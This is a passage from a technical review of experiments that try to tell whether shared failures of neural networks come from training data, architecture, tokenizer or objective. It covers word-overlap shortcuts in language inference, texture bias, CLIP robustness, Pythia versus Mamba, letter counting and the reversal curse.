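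Unlike the toy networks, the transformers remained vulnerable to attack even when that layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Interference in earlier layers might explain this, or the attacks might have a different cause. In transformers without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference between classes in the last layer therefore accounts for much of the pattern of attacks in strongly compressed networks, but little of it in the least compressed one. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

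## Shortcuts and experiments that change the data

If models of different designs share a shortcut and all lose it after the same change to their training data, that is much better evidence for a data cause than failure transfer alone.

### Four models that ignored word order

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) ran this kind of test on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models judge a sentence to imply any other sentence made from its words. This overlap rule gives the right answer for "The lawyer was advised by the actor", which implies "The actor advised the lawyer", but the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

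The usual training collection, MNLI, favors learning the rule. Of its 392,702 sentence pairs, 2,158 support the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could keep the rule and make an exception for "not".

McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test with 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. HANS also covers two narrower versions of the rule. Under one, a sentence implies any unbroken run of words within it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the other, a sentence implies any complete clause within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

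The researchers trained four models on MNLI. DA treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, ESIM reads the words in sequence, SPINN follows the sentence's grammatical tree, and BERT is a pretrained transformer. All four did reasonably well on ordinary MNLI questions, but on HANS they nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. The researchers then retrained each model on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. The table shows accuracy before and after retraining on the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

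| Model | Any shared words | Unbroken run of words | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
| ESIM | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

Guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers scored 77% on pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow and 75% on pairs where it does, so hard items or bad labels alone don't explain the low scores. After retraining, the models still got at least 92% right where the rule works, so they had not just switched to answering "no". The additions made the training set about 8% larger, but adding that many ordinary sentences would hardly have had this effect. The failure therefore has a data cause in ESIM, SPINN and BERT.

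DA is different because it can't use word order. "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer" but not "The lawyer advised the actor". DA receives the same input for both pairs and has to give them the same answer, so no training data could teach it to get both right. But it can learn that words like "unless" and "probably" matter, which may be why it reached 100% on clauses.

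McCoy and colleagues say the original failures could come from the architecture, the training set or both, but they mainly blame the training set. One reason is that BERT scored 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, though it does well on other tests that require telling them apart. BERT apparently had the grammatical information but hadn't learned from MNLI to use it for inference. They think the architecture also had some influence. SPINN was trained on the same pairs as DA and ESIM but did better on the two narrower versions of the rule, which suggests that its tree structure helped it use the few counterexamples in MNLI. BERT's advantage is harder to interpret because it was also trained on a huge amount of other text.

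### How far the repair reaches

The retrained models might have memorised the 30 templates while still relying on the overlap rule. To check, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added examples and tested the models on the omitted ones. The table shows accuracy on three of these. In all three, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

| Omitted template | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
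|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 0% | 4% | 2% | 84% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The added data improved results on some new sentences but not others, and the effect varied by model. With relative clauses, the same data helped BERT far more than the other three models, though this could be due to BERT's pretraining instead of its architecture. On a separate test, BERT also improved from 28% to 73% on short comparisons, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

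Chance in training also affects how often a model fails. In the later study of 100 BERT runs by McCoy and colleagues, accuracy on pairs where the overlap rule fails ranged from 5% to 55%. The runs averaged 19% on subject-object swaps, which the BERT in the first study always got wrong.

Some of the failures hardly varied between runs. No run scored above 4% on passives, or above 14% on pairs where the unbroken-run rule fails. These failures are more likely to have a cause that every run shares, whether that is MNLI, BERT's architecture or its pretrained weights. Variation between runs is also too small to explain a jump from near zero to 100%.

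McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, so small chance differences decide which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this, finding that the runs that handled word order well and those that didn't lie in separate basins, regions of low loss divided by a barrier of higher loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest making runs more consistent by using either an architecture with a stronger built-in tendency towards the right rule or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

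### Inoculation with a few examples

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a cheaper test. It needs a trained model and a challenge set, a collection of items on which the model does unusually badly:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the original test and on the challenge test.
2. Continue training it on a small number of separate challenge examples, and stop when its score on original development items has not improved for five passes.
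3. Measure both accuracies again.

They tried the method on five challenge sets for language inference, using the models DA and ESIM, and on one for reading comprehension, using two other models. The table lists the three possible outcomes and how they interpret each.

| Outcome | Interpretation | Challenge sets |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge score catches up and the original score holds | The original training data lacked variety | Word overlap, negation |
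| Neither score changes | The model has a basic weakness | Spelling errors, length mismatch |
| The original score falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numerical reasoning, reading comprehension |

The word overlap set adds "and true is true" to the end of the second sentence, which lowers accuracy without changing the answer. After training on 100 of these examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI, ESIM recovered over 90% of the lost accuracy. DA also recovered quickly, but it later failed most of the overlap items in HANS even with 30,000 extra examples. A model can learn to ignore a stock phrase without learning anything about word order. So how easily a failure can be repaired depends on what the challenge set requires, even when two sets seem to test the same weakness.

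Scores can also recover for the wrong reason. ESIM closed the whole gap on numerical reasoning after training on 100 examples, far too few to learn arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80% on the numerical reasoning set. For instance, 35% of its items contain "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those have the answer "neutral". The model had probably replaced one shortcut with another. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions also fell. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off for questions about tables, where training on 100 to 300 altered examples raised scores on the challenge data but lowered them on the original data.

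A more basic problem is that a successful repair doesn't show where the fault arose. Suppose a network's design inclines it to the overlap rule even when nothing in its training data supports that rule. Training on a hundred counterexamples might still remove the failure, which inoculation would then count as a fault of the original data. The failure would have a data cause in the sense that adding those examples removes it, but the original data would not have taught the rule. To test whether MNLI teaches the rule, one could delete the pairs that support it, replace them with others, and retrain from scratch. If the failure remained, those pairs would not be needed to produce it.

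A failed repair also doesn't prove that the architecture is at fault. People can misspell words in many ways, so a few hundred misspelled sentences may not be enough to learn from. Liu and colleagues tried a version of ESIM that also takes individual letters as input, and it adapted no better. This makes ESIM's word-based input a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out a shortage of examples.

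### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Image classifiers have a well-known shortcut, which is to rely on texture more than shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. Four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose it much less often: 43% for AlexNet, 31% for GoogLeNet, 22% for ResNet-50 and 17% for VGG-16. This percentage is called a network's shape bias.

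Texture is a useful clue for classifying ImageNet photographs. BagNet-9, the network that uses only small patches, included the right class among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. That figure fell to 10% when it was trained and tested on the repainted photographs of Stylized-ImageNet, compared with 79% for a ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the stylized images, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The architecture had not changed, so the original bias toward texture has a data cause.

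Training on stylized images also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76% to 60%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried milder changes to the augmentation. Standard augmentation includes random crops that may keep as little as 8% of a photograph, which often destroys the object's outline but leaves its texture. Using central crops instead raised the shape bias of all four networks they tested by 5 to 9 percentage points.

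They then added several changes to the training of a ResNet-50, one after another. Each row of the table includes the changes above it.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distort colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Add blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Keep at least 64% of the photograph in each crop | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Apply the distortions more often | 55.2% | 72.0% |
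| Train for three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last step changes the length of training, not the images, so changes to the data account for the rise to 55%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about five points over the same steps, which is further evidence that texture helps with ImageNet.

A ResNet-50 trained to predict labels had a shape bias of 22%. When Hermann and colleagues trained it with the stronger augmentation and the training schedule used for SimCLR, a contrastive method, its shape bias rose to 40%. A ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR itself had a shape bias of 37%, so the training objective doesn't explain why SimCLR scored higher than the original label-predicting network.

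A network trained to recognise how far a picture has been rotated had a shape bias of 32%, but this figure is misleading, since the bias rose mainly because the network recognised fewer textures. It chose the correct shape for 14.2% of the conflicting pictures, barely more than the label-predicting network's 13.5%. In the augmentation experiment, by contrast, the share of pictures classified by shape more than tripled, from 11.7% to 38.3%.

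Changing the architecture had smaller effects. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention gave a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. But with the usual random crops, shape bias ranged from 11% for VGG-16 to 28% for AlexNet, so architecture still had some effect.

The networks may still have had information about shape. Hermann and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the internal outputs of a trained AlexNet, and it identified the shapes of the conflicting pictures more accurately (78%) than their textures (66%). As with BERT's information about subjects and objects, AlexNet had the information about shape but made little use of it in its answers.

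### Five possible causes of CLIP's robustness

ImageNet classifiers of many designs lose accuracy in a similar way on unfamiliar photographs. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the test set, most of them score about 12 percentage points lower than on the original, while CLIP loses only about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) investigated the reason for this difference in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*.

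A more accurate model usually does better on every test, so they needed a measure that separates robustness from accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β gives the expected score on the new test for an ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. If ordinary classifiers with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

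The five candidate causes of CLIP's robustness were the number of training images, the kind of images, the use of language in training, the use of written prompts in testing, and the contrastive objective. To test the role of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs and captions, using CLIP's method, and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both were about as robust as ordinary ImageNet classifiers and far less robust than CLIP.

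They also ran the reverse test with YFCC, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP's method does produce a robust model. They trained a transformer on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP training with the full captions. So CLIP's method produced a robust model from YFCC but not from ImageNet photographs, and a network trained on YFCC could become robust with hardly any use of language.

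The other possible causes did not explain the robustness either. Changing the prompts affected robustness no more than mixing in random guesses did, and several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet gave little or no robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on fewer images of the same kind lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution is the main cause.

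That conclusion was reached partly by ruling out other possible causes, so it depends on which causes were considered. Architecture wasn't one of them, because the CLIP paper had already reported that architecture and size didn't affect CLIP's robustness. Yet the transformer version of CLIP handled artificially distorted images far better than the ResNet-50 version. Fang and colleagues studied only natural changes, such as new photographs and sketches, so architecture may matter for only some kinds of unfamiliar image.

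"The training distribution" is also a broad cause. YFCC and much of ImageNet come from the same website, and the experiments don't show which photographs affect robustness. A follow-up, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question.

### The same data with different networks

All these experiments ask what happens when the data change. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) held the data fixed and changed the network. They made artificial data with two clues to the correct class. The core clue, z_c, points to the right class 90% of the time, and the shortcut clue, z_s, is usually a little less reliable. The input is a list of 100 numbers,

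x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

where w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each clue appears in the input. A large α makes a clue more "available", much as a background is more available than a small animal because it fills more of the photograph.

A statistically optimal classifier would consider how reliable each clue is and ignore how strongly it appears. The researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than this optimal classifier did. When the shortcut was 85% reliable but 64 times stronger than the core clue, networks relied on it too much, and the excess was larger in networks with more layers.

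The activation function, which a unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs, also mattered. Without a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, a network of any depth can only compute a linear function. Linear networks relied on the stronger clue only slightly too much, but adding a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function produced a clear bias. Since the data were the same, this excess reliance has an architecture cause.

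Hermann and colleagues also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the activation function is linear, the strength of a clue has no effect on how sensitive the network is to it. With ReLU, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core clue when

α_s μ_s > α_c μ_c

where μ measures reliability and is about 1.04 for a clue that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time. The less reliable clue therefore wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

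The pattern was similar in real photographs, where a ResNet-18 trained to classify birds relied on the background more than its reliability as a cue justified. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, made the network better at recognising birds in unusual settings. The background's influence on the answer depends on the network as well as on the background's size in the photographs.

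*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing the activation function can change which of two clues a network uses. Each training image joined a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, and either half was enough to predict the label. At test time, only one half was informative. Small fully connected networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digits and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative.

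The researchers then used an automatic search to find two new activation functions, one that favoured the digits and one that favoured the photographs. Each step trained a network with a candidate function, tested the network on images where only the desired half was informative, and adjusted the function. Networks trained with the finished functions on the same ambiguous images shifted towards one half or the other.

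This is a swap experiment on the architecture, but the search used extra data that showed which half to favour. An engineer without such data would not know which activation function to choose. Even with the photograph-favouring function, networks recognised photographs less well than networks trained on unambiguous data, and with enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digits.

### Planting a shortcut in two architectures

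Researchers who plant a shortcut in the data themselves can vary both the data and the architecture in one experiment. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits in ten textures and controlled how often the texture matched the digit. They pretrained a small convolutional network and a small attention network on these images, then fine-tuned both for one pass on images in which texture was a strong clue to the digit. The table shows how often each network named the correct digit when the texture matched a different one.

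| Texture matched the digit in pretraining | Convolutional network | Attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the time | 63.3% | 95.4% |
| Always | 3.2% | 48.0% |

Changing the data lowered accuracy by 60 points for the convolutional network and by 47 for the attention network. Changing the architecture changed accuracy by 32 points with the weaker clue and 45 with the perfect one. Both factors matter, and their interaction is only about 13 points. When the texture always matched, nothing in the pretraining images favoured the digit's shape over its texture as a clue, so the images alone can't explain why one network relied on texture so much more than the other.

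The attention network's advantage may not be general. In another of their experiments, with simple shapes and textures, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer both learned a highly predictive texture shortcut. When shape and texture conflicted, the convolutional network named the correct shape only 5.6% of the time, and the transformer only 3.8%. *SpurAudio* (2026) similarly reports that two convolutional networks for sound recognition both relied on background sounds as a shortcut.

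Park and colleagues also tested how long the benefit of better data lasts. They laid textures over CIFAR-10 photographs and trained two convolutional networks on the resulting images. When the texture matched the object in only 10% of training images, the networks named the correct object in 30.5% of images where texture and object conflicted, compared with 8.8% when it matched in 75%. One more pass through images with a highly predictive texture cut the 30.5% to 4.7%. After 48 passes, both rates were zero.

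In all these experiments, the shortcut comes from the data, and the network's design affects how readily the network learns it. But the effect of design can fade with enough training on the same ambiguous data, as it did with the activation function that favoured photographs. Comparing two architectures after a short training run may therefore show which one learns the shortcut sooner, even if both would eventually learn it.

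## Language models trained on the same data with different architectures

Released language models differ in too many ways to separate the effects of data from those of architecture, so some researchers have compared different architectures trained on the same text. If a failure persists when the architecture changes, the data remain a possible cause, but so do the tokenizer and the training objective.

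Most of these comparisons are between a transformer and a state-space model, both trained to predict the next token. Attention gives a transformer direct access to every earlier token. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new one, so it can't recover anything the summary has lost.

### A falsehood planted in the text

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compares five Pythia transformers with Mamba models of about the same size. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer. They also differ in some training settings and in parts of the network other than attention, so the comparison does not strictly isolate the effect of replacing attention.

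The researchers took 111 simple facts, such as the capital of Australia, and wrote a plausible false version of each ("Sydney"). They placed the false statement at the beginning, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines, among unrelated true statements, and then asked the model about the fact. This gave 666 items per model. The table leaves out the smallest pair because those two models often failed to use an inserted statement even when it was true.

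| Pythia / Mamba | Pythia repeats the falsehood | Mamba repeats the falsehood | Facts known without the text (of 111) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 (97%) | 427 (64%) | 41 / 54 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 (98%) | 542 (81%) | 27 / 97 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 (97%) | 186 (28%) | 83 / 105 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 (98%) | 566 (85%) | 95 / 103 |

The transformer repeated the falsehood more often in all four pairs. In the largest pair, the transformer Pythia alone repeated it on 90 items and Mamba alone on 6, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

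Mamba might have repeated fewer of the planted falsehoods because it missed the planted line or because it had learned more of the facts. To test the first explanation, Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that a model had got wrong without the text. In the long texts, the 790M Mamba model gave the planted answer for all 14 such facts, and the 2.8B model did so for 7 of 8. To test the second, they looked only at facts that both models in a pair got right without the text. In the long texts, the 2.8B Pythia model still repeated 264 of 279 falsehoods, while Mamba repeated 210.

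The second control is convincing, but the first is weaker. It rests on only eight facts for the largest Mamba model, and a planted line is easier to use when no stored answer competes with it. That model repeated 94% of the falsehoods in short texts and 76% in long ones, as one would expect if it sometimes failed to retrieve the line. Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that state-space models are known to be worse at recalling information from their context. The difference comes from the model family whether the model weighs the text against its stored knowledge or just reads the text less reliably, though the first explanation is more favorable to the model.

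It is also debatable which behaviour is the failure. Each prompt began with two worked examples whose instructions were to answer using only the text, so a model that answered "Sydney" was following them. Pythia's behaviour would be preferable for summarising a document, and Mamba's for guarding against false documents.

Four other transformers, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, were trained on different data and repeated at least 98.8% of the falsehoods in long texts. The Mamba models also learned from human writing, but they repeated the falsehoods less often. If Sadi and colleagues had tested only transformers, they would have found the same behaviour in every model of reasonable size, whatever its training data. They could then reasonably have attributed it to something all human writing has in common, such as the fact that statements in a passage are usually true.

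A simple transfer rate would have hidden this effect, because the rate can be high even when architecture clearly matters. The 2.8B Mamba model repeated 560 of the 650 falsehoods that its Pythia counterpart repeated, a transfer rate of 86%. But Mamba repeated 85% of all the falsehoods, so knowing that Pythia repeated a particular one barely helps predict whether Mamba did.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The gap is 13 percentage points in the largest pair and 69 in the next largest, with no steady trend. Only one model of each kind was trained at each size, so some of this unevenness may be due to chance in training.

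In long texts, the four Mamba models repeated 35% of false statements about who wrote a book but 67% of those about capitals. Sadi and colleagues suggest that a well-known author's name is closely associated with the book's title in the training text. If so, the data help determine which false statements Mamba repeats, though the same data do much less to keep Pythia from repeating them.

### Questions that both models fail

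Sadi and colleagues also gave the two 2.8B models 200 difficult factual questions without any accompanying text. Each model answered three correctly, and both gave false answers to the same 182. The researchers conclude that removing attention leaves this kind of failure unchanged, but caution that both models' scores are too close to zero for a small effect to show.

An overlap of 182 sounds like strong evidence of a common cause, but it isn't. Pythia gave 187 false answers and Mamba 195, with the remaining failures being refusals or unusable output. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be

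200 × (187/200) × (195/200) ≈ 182.3

The observed overlap is therefore what chance predicts. It is also the smallest overlap possible with these totals, since 187 + 195 − 200 = 182, so it cannot be used to tell whether the models fail for the same reason. A useful test would need questions that each model answers correctly about half the time.

The 111 simple facts come closer to this, and the architectures do differ on them. At every size, Mamba recalled more of them without the text, though the gap between Pythia's 27 and Mamba's 97 may partly reflect some peculiarity of the 1B Pythia model, which recalled fewer than the 410M one. So the claim that recall doesn't depend on architecture holds only for questions that neither model can answer.

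*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) provides more direct evidence that architecture affects how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu generated biographies of fictional people, showed each one to the models 100 times, and estimated how many bits each model had stored per weight. Mamba2 and two other models that keep a running summary stored about 40% more than transformers. If training is limited, a transformer could therefore lack a fact that a state-space model learned from the same text.

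### Reasoning in several steps

The same experiments show how hard it is to isolate an architectural cause. Mamba2 contains a small component that mixes each token's internal representation with those of its neighbours. When Allen-Zhu removed it, Mamba2 did no better than a much simpler design, gated linear attention. The component contributed more to Mamba2's performance than the state-space calculation the model is named after. Someone who only compared Mamba2 with a plain transformer could have attributed a difference to the state-space calculation when the small component caused it.

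Allen-Zhu added similar mixing layers to every architecture before comparing them. In one task, a model is given a shuffled list of links and must name the item a certain number of steps along the chain, without writing down intermediate steps. Transformers could follow 8 steps in one version and 16 in another, while the models with running summaries could follow about 4 in both. All the models were trained on the same data, so the shorter reach comes from the architecture.

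Lack of memory doesn't explain the failure, because the summaries had far more room than the whole list needed. Allen-Zhu found that these models made small errors even on one or two steps, and that the errors built up. For example, if each step were right 95% of the time, a chain of 4 steps would succeed 81% of the time and a chain of 16 only 44%.

Models with different architectures failed the same task after training on ordinary text. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then tested them on a two-step puzzle. The prompt lists three people's birth years and pairs each of three other people with the one in the first group born in the same year. The models then have to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Every architecture scored between 30% and 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among the three years.

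Allen-Zhu says failures at complex reasoning usually come from training data with too few examples of high and intermediate difficulty. The chain task supports this, since even the weaker architectures learned more than two steps from suitable data. But those models trained only on the artificial task, while the larger ones also had to learn everything else in ordinary text. A better test would be to retrain the larger models on ordinary text with two-step examples added. A data cause is likely but unproven, and longer training might also remove the failure.

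Small differences in score between these larger models mean little, because changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 4 percentage points on common tests and by up to 9 on one test of extracting information from documents.

### Similar predictions from three architectures

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) matched the training data more strictly. They trained a Pythia transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network), with six random seeds each. For a given seed, they trained all three architectures on the same passages in the same order, using the same tokenizer.

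From the 80th training step onwards, the log-probabilities of words in sentences the models had never seen correlated at 0.93 or more between models, including models of different architectures. If each model's log-probabilities are the sum of a part common to all the models and an independent part of its own, and the independent parts have equal variance, a correlation of 0.93 means that the common part accounts for 93% of the variance.

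This agreement is weaker evidence of shared failures than it looks, because any competent model will give a common word like "the" a much higher probability than a rare one like "ocelot" in most sentences. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word probabilities. Models can therefore agree closely without sharing a flaw, just as they can when test items differ in difficulty. Correlating what remains after removing the effects of these three measures would be more informative.

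The measure covers everyday word prediction and doesn't count mistakes, so failures could lie in the small part that the models don't share. The models also had only 130 to 169 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens, whereas the Pythia models in the Pile experiments trained on 300 billion. Architectures that agree early in training may diverge as they learn harder things.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word, rather than the data, may be the main cause of the similarity. They found the same stages of learning in models trained on two different collections, with predictions following single-word frequencies first and those of longer sequences later. However, both collections consist largely of English text. Word-sequence counts from one collection explained the predictions of models trained on the other almost as well as counts from the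 models' own data did, so the collections differed little in this respect. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the basic statistics of English.

### Letters hidden inside tokens

All the matched models above share a tokenizer, so these experiments can't detect failures that come from it. Altıntaş and colleagues found one such failure in their 14 models, which were built to differ only in their tokenizers. They tested the models on easy questions, then on the same questions rewritten with decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles. Thirteen models lost between 51% and 61% of their accuracy, while the fourteenth, which used the tokenizer from the XGLM model, lost only 11%.

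XGLM's tokenizer converts decorative characters to ordinary ones before the network receives them. Changing the tokenizer removed most of the failure with no new data, though a model with this tokenizer can't write decorative characters. Someone who looked only at the other thirteen models might have blamed the scarcity of decorated text in the training data, and adding more of it might also have helped.

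The researchers trained each model on the same number of tokens, so the amount of text differed between models. They then trained four more models on equal amounts of text and found that the unequal amounts didn't explain the differences in robustness.

Counting letters is a better-known problem, and researchers disagree about how much tokenizers contribute to it. Many 2024 models miscounted the letters in words as short as "strawberry". *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) calls the tokenizer a key factor, because the network receives chunks of words and has to know which letters each chunk contains. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, and concluded that the main problem is the counting itself. *CharBench* (2025) likewise reports that accuracy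 depended more on the number of occurrences than on how the tokenizer split the word.

These last two results show that exactly how a word is split matters little. They don't show that splitting words into chunks is harmless, because the models received chunks in every case. A tokenizer could make all words hard without the effect showing up in a comparison of one word with another.

*LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) gave models the tested word one letter at a time. This didn't fix their counting, and the paper rejects the tokenizer explanation. But the experiment changed the tokens only at test time. The models had learned from text in which words rarely appear as strings of single letters, so this isn't the same as training with a different tokenizer.

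Models that read bytes, roughly one per letter in English, do provide that comparison. The table shows how well the models in two studies edited words. The ranges for the first study cover five pairs of models.

| Task | *Byte Language Models* (2026): chunks | Same study: bytes | *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025): chunks | Same study: bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a word contains a letter | 67–79% | 99–100% | 67% | 60% |
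| Delete a letter | 24–41% | 99–100% | 16% | 22% |
| Insert a letter | 17–32% | 99–100% | 10% | 8% |
| Swap two letters | 3–18% | 99–100% | 2% | 2% |

Reading bytes almost eliminates the failures in the first study but makes hardly any difference in the second. This may be partly because the first study tested its models after fine-tuning on instructions. Either way, access to the letters is not enough for a model to learn to edit them.

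*Bolmo* (2025) helps explain this by changing both the data and the tokenizer. It started with Olmo 3, which reads text in chunks and scored 56.9 on the same kind of editing tasks. After more training on a text mix that was about 0.04% such tasks, Olmo 3 scored 72.9. A version converted to read bytes and trained on the same mix scored 78.6. The practice words and the test words didn't overlap, so memorised answers can't explain the gains.

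The new data therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the original model and the byte version, with the tokenizer unchanged. The researchers also observed that byte models didn't learn these skills in their short training without the extra tasks. Poor letter editing is thus a failure with a data cause, and the tokenizer affects how much of it the data can repair. Converting the whole model looks like an expensive remedy for a problem that a small amount of practice mostly fixes, unless one has other reasons to prefer bytes. (There may be little cost to general ability: *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (2026) found a byte model much better on letter tasks, with no clear winner on general tests.)

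### The reversal curse

Suppose a model's training text includes the made-up sentence "Ada Quill wrote The Glass Orchard". The model may learn to answer "What did Ada Quill write?" but fail on "Who wrote The Glass Orchard?". Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. Models from different developers could easily share this failure, and an obvious possible cause is the training text, which often gives a fact in only one order.

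The training objective is another. A model that reads from left to right learns to make the following probability high for each text:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on the sentence about Ada Quill rewards the model for predicting the title from the author, but not directly for predicting the author from the title. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) adds that if two tokens appear in only one order during training, the weights for the opposite order hardly change. The models can reverse a fact when it is in the prompt, but have difficulty reversing facts stored in the weights.

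This explanation doesn't depend on attention. A Mamba model also predicts from left to right, so it should have the same problem. Replacing Pythia with Mamba would then leave the failure in place, and someone might wrongly conclude that the data alone caused it.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) fixed much of the failure by training on every text twice, once as written and once with its words in reverse order, while keeping chosen phrases, such as names, in their original order. This gave far better results on reversed questions than ordinary training with the same amount of computation. It also improved results on standard tests when it used the same original text as ordinary training but more computation.

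Whether training on reversed text changes the data or the objective is partly a matter of description, because training a left-to-right model on reversed text amounts to training it to predict ordinary text from right to left. Reversing the text adds no facts, so the original text evidently held enough information to avoid the failure. But the failure also disappears if the data state each fact in both orders, so the reversal curse has causes in both the data and the objective. Golovneva and colleagues doubt that collecting more text would be enough, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

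Masked diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. They show the reversal curse less, which fits the idea that left-to-right training is partly responsible. But training order may not explain the whole difference, because filling the gap in "___ wrote The Glass Orchard" isn't quite the same task as completing "The author of The Glass Orchard is ___". These models also let information flow in both directions, so they differ from ordinary language models in architecture as well as training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure only partly to the training objective.

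Left-to-right generation may cause another widely shared failure, in which a model states one wrong fact and then makes more errors that build on it. A popular explanation is that the model has the correct information but continues with text that is consistent with its first answer. Sadi and colleagues tested this on 111 answers from three chatbots. They replaced the first wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, which reduced the share of answers with later errors from 92.5% to 48.1%.

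They then inserted a different wrong fact instead of the correction, and it worked about as well. When they asked the original question on its own, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of 111 cases. So the models mostly hadn't known the truth, and the correction didn't work by freeing them to use it. Without the second wrong fact as a control, the experiment would have seemed to confirm the popular explanation. Experiments that repair a failure by changing the training data need a similar control, an equally large change that shouldn't help.

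### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

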